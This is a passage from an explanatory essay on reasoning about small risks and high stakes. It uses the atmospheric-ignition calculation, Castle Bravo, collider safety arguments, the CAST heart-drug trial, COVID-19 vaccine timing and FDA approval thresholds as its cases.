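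Here $L$ is the death of everyone, which in 1945 meant about 2.3 billion people. A one-in-a-million chance of that amounts to 2,300 expected deaths, which someone who believed the bomb would shorten the war might accept. A one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to 2.3 million. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, thought the project should hold off if there was any real chance of killing everyone. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. The decision depended on a very small probability that the physicists had to calculate.

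Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the calculation in a report of August 1946. It compares two rates. Suppose that a bomb has heated a mass of air so much that nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse:

- The air gains energy from each reaction, which throws out fast particles that heat their surroundings.
- It loses energy because the hot nuclei pass some of theirs to electrons, and the electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes.

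The burning can spread only if the gains exceed the losses at some temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. In their most pessimistic version, every pair of nuclei that came into contact reacted, each reaction released the most energy any plausible reaction could, and the particles deposited all of it where the reaction took place. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

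The energy losses did not exceed the gains by much, however. The *safety factor*, which is the ratio of losses to gains, falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. There was a further margin because a bomb would have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature. If the hot region is too small, the fast particles escape and the reaction stops. The region would need a radius of more than 50 metres, and heating it would take the complete fission of over a million kilograms of material, compared with the 6 kilograms in the Trinity bomb. In a region that large, radiation would also collide with the hot electrons on its way out and carry off more of their energy.

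Konopinski and his colleagues could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, though they thought it a distant possibility. They wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complex and had little experimental data behind it. A laboratory measurement of how nitrogen nuclei react would have been equivalent to the component tests on Little Boy, because it would have tested a premise of the argument without any risk to the atmosphere. Their report came out thirteen months after Trinity, so the people who went ahead in July 1945 had to rely on earlier versions of the reasoning.

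Later work supports the conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory in California, studied what it would take to make a planet's air or oceans burn and found that neither could happen on Earth. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as they contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite them.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off fusion, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb yielded 15 megatons (equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT), more than predicted. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a predicted maximum of 6 megatons, while *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons.

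The designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two isotopes of lithium. They were counting on lithium-6, which, when hit by a neutron, produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected little from lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium. But the explosion's fast neutrons made lithium-7 produce tritium too, along with a spare neutron each time. The extra tritium increased the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium. Ord and colleagues describe lithium-7 as contributing most of the energy, which simplifies the physics. Wellerstein attributes 10 of the 15 megatons to fission, so lithium-7 probably contributed more by supplying neutrons than through its own energy.

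It is less clear whether the designers overlooked lithium-7 or considered it and misjudged it. Wellerstein wrote in reply to a reader that, as he understood it, they had considered it but were unsure whether it would burn well. If so, they had reason to give a wider range of yields, and their error was partly one of calibration.

The Castle Bravo explosion spread fallout over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation, and the military had to evacuate the atolls of Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik. The fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Some of the islands stayed contaminated for much longer than the US Atomic Energy Commission had expected.

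The yield was only part of the problem. The bomb also exploded at ground level on a coral reef, and coral breaks into particles big enough to fall back to earth while they are still highly radioactive. The Mike test of 1952, also a large explosion on coral, could have shown this, but the wind carried its fallout over open sea, and the monitoring stations seem to have been only on islands. Many planners mistook the lack of measurements for evidence that Mike had produced very little fallout.

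The Bravo test showed its designers that their new fuel worked, but they had only calculated that the test would be safe. They had discounted one reaction, which made the yield about 2.5 times the predicted maximum. An error that large in the energy gained by burning air would exceed the lowest safety factor against igniting the atmosphere. Konopinski and his colleagues had allowed for such errors by exaggerating the gain, and no bomb could heat enough air to get near the point where that factor applied. Still, Bravo is a reason not to assume that a calculation is exact just because the stakes are high and the physicist is good.

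### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this worry into a formula. They begin with a safety report that concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Because the report relies on an argument to reach that figure, the figure is really an estimate of the probability of catastrophe *given* that the argument is sound. *Argument error* is the possibility that the argument is unsound.

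Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is flawed, so the probability of catastrophe splits into two parts:

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A).$$

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying that rule to each part gives

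$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, which is one in a billion. Suppose that the argument looks very solid and has one chance in a thousand of being flawed. Suppose also that a catastrophe is unlikely even if it is flawed, and put that probability at one in a thousand too. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6},$$

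or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been wrong.

The correction matters only when the original estimate is tiny and the possible harm is serious. If a report puts the risk at 10 per cent, an extra one in a million makes no practical difference. A householder can ignore an extra one-in-a-million chance of a fire, but nobody should ignore that chance when a billion lives are at stake. Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion.

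Ord and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to estimate how often careful arguments are wrong. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, but one statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. These rates are only a rough guide to errors in a physics report, because physicists have more time than a nurse and some of their mistakes may not affect the conclusion. Still, the example used a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and that chance would have to fall to one in a million before it contributed no more to the total risk than the report's own estimate.

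They also divide the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail separately. Bethe caught a calculation error in the Creutz results. Bravo's designers knew the relevant theory but used too narrow a model of the reactions. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the way it loses heat. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which generates heat inside the Earth, so the theory available to him was incomplete. If the theory, the model and the calculations each have a 99 per cent chance of being adequate, given that the others are, the whole argument has about a 97 per cent chance. (An agent may also have reason to doubt its own faculties, which are what it would use to check all three.)

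### Was the gun bomb a certainty?

A later account, *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (Carr, 2020), goes beyond the laboratory's confidence, stating that the scientists knew the bomb would work and that this was "a mathematical certainty". Carr relies on Dick Malenfant, a retired Los Alamos physicist, who told him that the Dragon experiments were crucial to the proof that an explosive reaction could occur.

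Mathematics can make a conclusion certain only if the premises are certain, and the premises here concerned a particular gun, a particular mass of uranium and a set of fuses that had to work in a falling bomb. Suppose that the calculations left one chance in a million of a dud, that there was one chance in a hundred of a serious flaw in the reasoning, and that, if there was one, the bomb would fail one time in ten. The overall probability of a dud would then be about 1 in 1,000. Experiments like Dragon make a flaw less likely, though still possible, because they replace some of the theory with observation.

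The laboratory had also been wrong about the plutonium gun, which it thought was the safest design until Segrè's measurements showed that an isotope in the plutonium made it unworkable. The uranium gun did not have that fault, and by 1945 the physicists knew exactly what to check for. But the earlier failure was still a reason to allow for surprises in the uranium design.

The explosion over Hiroshima does not settle the matter either, because a bomb with a 10 per cent chance of failing would still work nine times out of ten. Someone might have thought beforehand that the chance of failure was equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent. After one success, that person should raise the probability that it was zero from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

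"Mathematical certainty" is therefore an overstatement, but that does not mean the laboratory should have tested the bomb. If the chance of a dud was 1 in 1,000, using the bomb untested had a lower expected loss than holding off, unless a dud was more than 1,000 times as bad as not using the bomb. At 1 in 100, a dud would have to be more than 100 times as bad. The planners needed only a low probability of failure, and the component tests gave them good reason to believe it was low. A 1 in 1,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere, however, would have been far too high.

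### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues wrote their paper because some people thought another kind of experiment might destroy the world. Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up, critics feared that the collisions might produce a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or *strange matter*, a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. They also feared that the collisions might disturb empty space, if it is not in its most stable state, and start a change that spread outwards at the speed of light.

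Physicists answered mainly that the Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, natural particles that often have more energy than any collider can produce. Cosmic rays also strike stars, and one influential analysis for the New York collider combined this evidence with the rate at which stars explode to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

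The cosmic-ray argument had a gap, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. People can observe only a planet that has survived. Even if planets were often destroyed, every observer would be on one that hadn't been, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by taking into account when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, so the Earth's late formation makes frequent disasters unlikely. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year. By then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the uncorrected argument.

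For the Geneva collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. There were about 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of destroying the Earth must be below

$$\frac{1{,}000}{6.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Suppose, generously, that the safety argument has only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. Then the probability of disaster *if it is flawed* has to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and his colleagues thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without an argument for it. They said that the existing safety report should not be treated as final, though they did not claim that the collider was dangerous. The collider has since run for years without harm. That record is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary machine, because Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies to it too.

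### Why a second argument helps

The best way to make a flawed argument less dangerous is to add another that does not depend on it. In the earlier example, the risk rose from one in a billion to one in a million. Suppose instead that there are two arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that either one, if sound, would put the risk at one in a billion. If their flaws are independent, both arguments fail only once in a million cases. If the chance of disaster when both fail is still one in a thousand, the total risk falls to about 2 in a billion.

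As with shells from a single crate, the result depends mostly on independence. If the two arguments instead shared an assumption that had one chance in 10,000 of being false, the total would be about one in ten million, some fifty times higher than if they were independent. Checking each argument more carefully would help little unless the checks covered the shared assumption.

In their study of black holes, for example, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that several physical theories all imply that tiny black holes decay almost at once. In case that was wrong, they also argued that a stable black hole made by a cosmic ray would normally carry an electric charge, which would help to stop it inside a planet or star. Cosmic-ray black holes might pass harmlessly through the Earth while slower ones from a collider stayed behind, but only if black holes were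 stable and could also shed their charge, and known physics counts against that combination.

In case this second argument also failed, Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a stable, uncharged black hole would grow. In some scenarios it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. In the rest, cosmic rays would also have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. This last argument seems the most valuable addition, because it relies on observations of old stars and far less on the theories behind the other two.

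Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat important calculations, and that one team try to show that there is a risk while another tries to estimate it objectively. Before Castle Bravo, a second group using the same model could have found arithmetic errors, but it would have made the same mistake about lithium-7.

### Can anyone inflate a risk this way?

The formula needs a value for the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, and nobody can measure it. The result depends heavily on the value chosen, as the same one-in-a-billion report shows:

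| Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, criticises arguments that give a claim with very high stakes a probability such as 1 per cent, then rest their case on the size of the stakes. He is writing about longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a leading moral priority, and not about Ord and his colleagues, but the objection applies to them too. Countless strange things could happen, and since many exclude one another, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Most of them must therefore be extremely improbable. Thorstad's example is a future in which everyone has to listen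 to Christmas carols for ever, to which he would assign a probability below $10^{-100}$. Anyone who assigns a higher probability to an unlikely claim should have to argue for it.

This counts somewhat against the collider calculation. For strange matter to destroy the Earth, it would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider would have to produce negatively charged lumps of it, and those lumps would have to react readily enough with nuclei to keep growing. If a flaw in the safety argument left each condition with a 1 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of disaster would be one in a million, far below the 0.15 per cent limit. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument, and after they repaired it the estimated risk was still tiny.

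Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad can't treat his own low probabilities as the default and expect everyone else to justify theirs. Chappell added that refusing to give any probability usually amounts to giving zero, which may be the least defensible figure of all. He said his original point was about how expected value works, and that he had used 1 per cent only as an illustration.

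Ord and his colleagues had faced a similar complaint, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They replied that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do so, which means that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel. Their formula also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value. The 10 per cent chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

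That last calculation assumes that one in a million is the right answer if they are correct, so it does not answer Thorstad's complaint about where the numbers come from. The reply about pencils is better because it ties the probability to a mechanism. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and a bomb heats the air, so Teller had grounds for worry that do not exist for pencils. It was worth calculating how much energy the burning air would lose and measuring the reaction that physicists had to guess at in that calculation.

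## Heart-rhythm drugs and COVID-19 vaccines: harm from haste and harm from waiting

The physicists of 1945 could test whether a bomb would ignite the air only by exploding one and risking that disaster. Doctors can usually test a drug more safely, by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others and comparing the number of deaths. In the 1980s, though, American doctors relied on a persuasive argument instead of such a trial when they prescribed heart-rhythm drugs, and the drugs killed some of their patients. In 2020, hundreds of thousands of people died of COVID-19 while companies tested vaccines that turned out to work.

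### The argument for suppressing extra heartbeats

A heart attack often damages both the heart muscle and the tissue that carries its electrical signals. Afterwards the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, may contract too early, before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes the philosopher Jeremy Howick's account of why doctors wanted to suppress these extra beats. The reasoning went roughly like this:

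- Survivors of a heart attack who have frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
- An extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the chamber quivers instead of pumping, and which kills within minutes if nobody treats it.
- The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats.
- The drugs should therefore prevent sudden deaths.

Doctors had good evidence that extra beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed these beats, but no direct evidence that patients who took the drugs lived longer. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with existing heart disease.

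The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had been recruited by the end of March 1989, of whom 1,727 responded to encainide, flecainide or moricizine. Only those 1,727 entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to take the drug or a placebo.

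The drugs had already suppressed extra beats in every patient in the comparison, so the trial tested the one step nobody had checked, whether suppressing those beats reduced deaths. Excluding patients whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress also favoured the drugs.

By March 1989, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial early. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. They break down as follows:

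| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. If 100,000 similar patients had taken the drugs for ten months, about 4,800 of them would have died as a result. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of a fatal rhythm before treatment. The drugs therefore had few deaths to prevent.

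The trial continued with moricizine under the name CAST-II, and the investigators changed the entry rules to enrol patients at higher risk (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992)). CAST-II also ended early, with more deaths among patients taking the drug.

### The faulty step

Extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them would not necessarily prevent it. Scarred muscle with a poor blood supply can produce both the extra beats and the fatal rhythms, in which case suppressing the beats does not remove the danger. That would explain why the drugs did not save lives, but they also caused deaths, so they must have had some other effect. They block the channels that carry sodium into heart cells, which slows the electrical signal. In damaged muscle, a slower signal can set off the kind of rhythm the drugs were meant to prevent. The trial's investigators said they did not know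 the mechanism. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply.

The number of extra beats was a *surrogate*, a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. A doctor tracking it would have seen every patient improve. The usual warning signs, fainting and non-fatal rhythm disturbances, were about equally common in the two groups. Doctors could have detected the harm only by comparing deaths among patients on the drugs with deaths among patients on placebo.

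Causal reasoning about the body still has some value. The philosopher Bennett Holman, whose account the same article on sponsorship bias follows, thinks the case reveals more about the drug industry's influence over what doctors came to believe than about such reasoning. Reasoning from mechanisms has also kept useful drugs from patients. Doctors long withheld beta-blockers, which slow the heart, from patients with heart failure because a weak heart seemed to need every beat. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, unexpected trial results brought those drugs into widespread use.

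CAST may have made doctors too cautious. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the trial's result, which came from heart attack survivors, to people with quite different heart conditions, without data on those people. CAST's preliminary report had said that nobody knew whether the result applied to other patients.

### Was the placebo group unethical?

Some doctors had objected to the trial before it began, because it left patients with a known risk factor untreated. If the drugs worked, people in the placebo group would die so that researchers could measure the benefit. A common answer is *equipoise*, the principle that doctors may assign treatments by chance when they are genuinely uncertain which is better, but this doesn't answer the objection of a doctor who feels sure. How certain would a doctor have to be before the trial was a bad idea?

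Suppose the drugs would save one patient in 100 if they worked and kill one in 21 if they were harmful. The second figure is the actual toll, known only in hindsight. A doctor who was 95 per cent sure that the drugs worked would expect them to save about 0.7 lives per 100 patients, so prescribing them made sense. Giving 750 patients a placebo instead would lead to about five more expected deaths. But if the trial settled the question, it would also give a 5 per cent chance of preventing about 4,800 deaths among the next 100,000 patients, an expected saving of about 240 lives. On these figures, the doctor should oppose the trial only if more than 99.8 per cent sure that the drugs worked. Nobody had grounds for that much confidence, because the belief that they worked rested on a step that no one had tested.

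The patients given a placebo turned out to be better off. If all 743 of them had taken the drugs and died at the same rate as the patients who did, about 36 more of them would have died.

### Eleven months from design to use

Vaccines against COVID-19 put the cost on the other side. Moderna, an American company, and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. The rest of 2020 went on testing and manufacture:

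| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists publish the genome |
| 13 January | Moderna's design is final |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it |
| 27 July | Phase 3 trials begin for Moderna's vaccine and for a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first results |
| 2 December | Britain authorises their vaccine |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it |

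*Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack et al., 2020) describes Pfizer and BioNTech's phase 3 trial, the large comparison with a placebo that regulators normally require. The trial had about 43,000 participants and recorded 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Its speed depended on the epidemic, because the investigators had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. The companies had planned to look at the results after 32 cases, but they agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to drop that early look, and there were 94 cases by the time they first looked.

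Governments had reported about 650,000 deaths from COVID-19 when the phase 3 trials began, and about 1.5 million when Britain authorised the vaccine. So about 850,000 people died during the last stage of testing, and probably many more whom the official counts missed.

Once in use, the vaccines saved a great many lives, though estimates of how many differ widely. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination*, compared the actual epidemic in 185 countries and territories with a simulated one without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, or 19.8 million when they fitted the model to excess deaths (deaths above the number normally expected). Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated only about 2.5 million for the whole period from 2020 to 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They assumed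 lower death rates among infected people and less protection from the vaccines than Watson and colleagues did.

None of these numbers measures the harm done by the delay, because a vaccine prevents deaths only if there are doses to inject, and in the summer of 2020 there were hardly any. Pfizer and BioNTech expected to make at most 50 million doses by the end of the year, enough for 25 million people. A very generous estimate assumes that all of them were ready in August and went to old people. If 5 per cent of those people would otherwise have caught the virus by December, 3 per cent of the infected would have died, and the vaccine prevented nine in ten of those deaths, then the delay led to about 34,000 deaths, which is terrible but a small fraction of 850,000.

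### Releasing the vaccine early

Some governments did not wait. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after trials in 76 people, and China had begun giving vaccines to selected groups a few weeks earlier. People who wanted early release in other countries could argue that the first trials had shown strong immune responses, that old people were in great danger, and that anyone who preferred to wait could do so.

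However, an immune response is a surrogate, much like a count of extra beats. The German company CureVac used the same general method as Moderna and Pfizer, but its vaccine was only 48 per cent effective in a large trial. In 2020 it was not obvious which candidates would do well.

An untested vaccine might also do harm, and small trials are very poor at finding uncommon harms. If a side effect strikes one person in $m$, the chance that a trial of $n$ vaccinated people contains at least one case is about $1-e^{-n/m}$:

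| Side effect strikes | 500 people vaccinated | 20,000 people vaccinated | 1 million people vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 86% | almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 18% | almost certain |

A fatal side effect in one person in 1,000 would have killed 25,000 of the 25 million people in the example, nearly cancelling the benefit. A trial of 500 would probably have missed it, and a phase 3 trial would almost certainly have contained several cases. (Investigators also have to recognise that the vaccine caused them, which takes more than one case.)

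The harms that appeared after COVID-19 vaccination were rare. In the spring of 2021, European regulators linked AstraZeneca's vaccine to an unusual combination of blood clots and low platelets. In Britain this affected roughly one recipient in 100,000, and was more common in the young than the old. Britain then steered people under 30, and later those under 40, towards other vaccines. American doctors reported inflammation of the heart in about one in 25,000 males aged 12 to 29 after a second dose of the Moderna or Pfizer vaccine.

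These harms, which critics of fast authorisation sometimes cite, are weak evidence for having waited longer. Following the same 20,000 vaccinated people for another year would not have revealed a clotting problem that affects one in 100,000 soon after the injection. Finding it would have required either a trial of several hundred thousand people or careful monitoring of vaccines already in use. The harms are stronger evidence against skipping phase 3, because they show that new vaccines have side effects nobody predicted. Before the large trials, nobody could have known that the worst side effects would be so rare.

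### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed a faster way to test coronavirus vaccines in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*. In a *human challenge trial*, investigators give volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, then deliberately expose them all to the virus. This requires far fewer volunteers than an ordinary trial, and investigators do not have to wait for an epidemic to infect them.

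The risk to young, healthy volunteers was small. Levin and colleagues (2020) estimated that COVID-19 killed about one in 10,000 infected people aged 25. If a trial infected 100 volunteers of that age, the chance that any of them would die was about 1 per cent. That risk looks well worth taking to get a vaccine even a few days sooner, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part.

Opponents pointed out that there was no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill, and nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, so informed consent was difficult. These are reasons for care, but societies let people take comparable risks for others, such as by donating a kidney.

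The practical objections seem stronger. Investigators first had to grow the virus to a medical standard and find a dose that infected people reliably without making them very ill. The first such study, in Britain, did not infect any volunteers until March 2021, three months after the vaccine came into use. Killingley and colleagues (2022) report that 18 volunteers became infected and none became seriously ill. An earlier start would have helped, but some months of preparation were unavoidable.

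Even a successful challenge trial would have shown only that a vaccine protected people in their twenties from mild infection, not whether it kept people in their eighties alive, which was the main question. With a hundred or so participants, it would also have revealed almost nothing about side effects, so regulators would still have wanted to observe thousands of vaccinated people. The FDA required about two months of such observation after the second dose for at least half the participants. A challenge trial could have shortened the wait for evidence that the vaccine worked, but for most of 2020 other things were also delaying its use.

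Challenge trials might have been most useful for ruling out ineffective vaccines early, since there is little point in testing a vaccine on 40,000 people if it fails to protect healthy 25-year-olds.

### Making the doses before the results

Normally a company builds up production only after a vaccine has passed its trials, because it would lose most of the money if the vaccine failed. In 2020 governments paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running. Under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, the government took on much of the financial risk for several vaccines. It promised Pfizer \$1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine won authorisation.

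Let $p$ be the probability that the vaccine fails, $K$ the money lost if it does, and $B$ the benefit of having doses ready on the day it passes. Making doses early is worth it when

$$(1-p)B > pK.$$

Suppose that a batch costs \$1 billion, that the vaccine is as likely to fail as to pass, and that having the batch ready would save 10,000 lives if it passes. The government then expects to waste \$500 million and save 5,000 lives, which is \$100,000 per life, and few public programmes save lives at so low a cost.

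A company can throw away vaccine doses if the trial fails, but it can't undo an injection. Making doses early therefore prevented much of the harm from delay without reducing safety, because nobody outside the trials received the vaccine before the results were in. It also made each day of testing towards the end more harmful, since doses that could have been saving lives were already in freezers.

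### A standard of proof that depends on the disease

Regulators tend to demand the same standard of evidence for everything. By convention, a drug that does not work may have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what this limit should be to minimise total harm to patients.

They suppose that a drug either works or is useless and has side effects, with equal prior probability. Let $N$ be the number of people with the disease and $n$ the number in each half of the trial. The loss per patient is $c_1$ if the regulator approves a useless drug and $c_2$ if it rejects one that works. The chances of these two errors are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected loss is then

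$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c_1\,(N\alpha + n) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_2 N\,(\beta + \gamma n).$$

The first half covers useless drugs, which harm everyone who takes them after a false approval and the $n$ people who took them in the trial. The second half covers drugs that work, and there $\gamma n$ is the harm from delay, because enrolling more people makes every patient wait longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo set $\gamma$ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 people in each group does 4 per cent as much harm as rejecting the drug would.

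The trial boils down to a score, which averages 0 if the drug is useless and $d$ if it works, where $d$ grows with the square root of $n$. The regulator approves the drug if the score passes a cut-off $\lambda$. Raising the cut-off prevents some false approvals and causes some false rejections, and at the best cut-off the two effects balance. That happens when the likelihood ratio of "works" to "useless" equals $c_1/c_2$. For a bell-shaped score this gives

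$$\lambda = \frac{d}{2} - \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{c_2}{c_1}.$$

If the errors are equally bad, the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. It is lower for worse diseases. A computer then tries different values of $n$ to find the trial with the lowest expected loss.

For the losses, Montazerhodjat and Lo used American health statistics from 2010. They measured a disease's severity as

$$c_2 = \frac{\text{deaths} + \text{years lived with disability}}{\text{deaths} + \text{people living with the disease}},$$

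where a year of disability counts for more the worse the disability is. The same formula applied to harm from medical treatment gave $c_1 = 0.07$. As a check, the CAST drugs caused about 0.05 extra deaths per patient in ten months, so 0.07 does not look like an underestimate. The results for a lethal cancer and a relatively mild one were very different:

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
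| Severity | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| People with the disease | 22,670 | 3.7 million |
| People in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Cut-off score | 0.587 | 2.252 |
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance of approving a drug that works | 98.8% | 98.2% |

In other words, the regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if, after the trial, it has at least a 9 per cent chance of working. For prostate cancer the figure is about 58 per cent. The conventional false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent, in a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works, would be ideal for a disease with a severity of about 0.02 and 17,500 patients. The later published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ideal false-positive rates of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for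 prostate cancer.

*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) independently supports the claim that regulators are too cautious. It argues that the FDA gives too much weight to harm from drugs it approves and too little to harm from drugs it keeps off the market, partly because it wants to avoid blame. People can identify a patient killed by an approved drug, but not one whom a rejected drug would have saved.

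### How far to trust the 28 per cent

The figure for pancreatic cancer is fragile. Montazerhodjat and Lo themselves say that it rises to 51.2 per cent if the prior probability that the drug works is 60 per cent instead of 50. Their formulas also show what happens when the assumptions are less favourable:

| Assumption about drugs for pancreatic cancer | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|
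| Six in ten work | 51.2% |
| Half work | 27.9% |
| One in ten works | about 4% |
| Half work, but remove only a tenth of the harm | about 4% |

The last row matters because a working drug in the model removes the entire burden of the disease, whereas real cancer drugs often extend life by a few months. Under either of the less optimistic assumptions, most of the case for a laxer standard disappears, although 4 per cent is still above 2.5 per cent.

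As with the shells, a small error in the prior does little damage. If half of drugs work and the regulator thinks that six in ten do, the rate of false approvals nearly doubles, but the trial is also shorter, so the expected loss rises by only about 5 per cent. But if only one in ten works and the regulator assumes half, the expected loss is about 70 per cent higher than it would be with the correct prior. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the FDA's description of a prior as information from before the study rather than personal belief. The record of earlier drugs for the same disease would be a natural starting point for setting the prior.

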